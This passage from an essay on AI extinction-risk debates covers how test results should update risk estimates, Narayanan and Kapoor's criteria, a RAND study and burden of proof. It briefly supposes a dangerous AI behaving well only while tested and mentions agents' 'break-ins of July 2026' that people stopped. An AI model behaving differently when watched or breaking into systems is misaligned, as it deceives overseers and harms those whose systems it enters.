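The steps leading to extinction are easier to test, as long as people decide beforehand what would count as evidence. Some people who fear AI argue that a dangerous system would behave well during testing. This may be true, but if good behavior never lowers their estimate of the danger, bad behavior shouldn't raise it. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and expects half of dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones to misbehave in a test. Misbehavior should raise the estimate to 36%,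 and good behavior should lower it to 6%. A skeptic who blames every bad result on the test's design but is reassured by every good one makes the same mistake in reverse.

Narayanan and Kapoor have said fairly clearly what would change their minds. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they believed this, they would want the safe transition to AGI to be a global priority. They accepted the 96% but not the forecast's definition of human-level intelligence, which relied on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. AI's recent successes in mathematics therefore wouldn't persuade them, but evidence that AI can do whole jobs might come closer.

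One reason Shermer gave in 2017 for not worrying about AI was that it had developed much more slowly than predicted, leaving plenty of time to add safeguards. Progress has since been faster than most forecasters expected, so this reason no longer holds. His argument about long chains doesn't depend on it, however.

In an article carried by Common Dreams (2025), Michael Vermeer says he proposed his study at RAND because he doubted that AI was an extinction threat. His team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively such a threat, and could not rule out extinction.

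In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the skeptics cared most about demonstrations of dangerous abilities, while the concerned experts cared most about progress in alignment research. By the skeptics' standard, the break-ins of July 2026 should have raised their estimates of the risk at least a little, even though people stopped the agents.

Nobody can yet prove that a future superintelligence would be catastrophic or that it would be safe, so whether to restrict AI largely depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on people who want restrictions, because they think a government shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their essay therefore examines why risk estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low. Yampolskiy puts the burden on developers instead.

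The two rules conflict less if the burden of proof depends on what someone wants to do. Making companies report serious incidents does little harm, so even weak evidence of danger may justify it. Banning the open release of AI models would take something useful away from many people, and stopping AI development altogether would take away much more, so both require stronger evidence. But a company that wants to release a system it can't reliably monitor should also need strong evidence that the system is safe, because the people it would put at risk haven't agreed to it.
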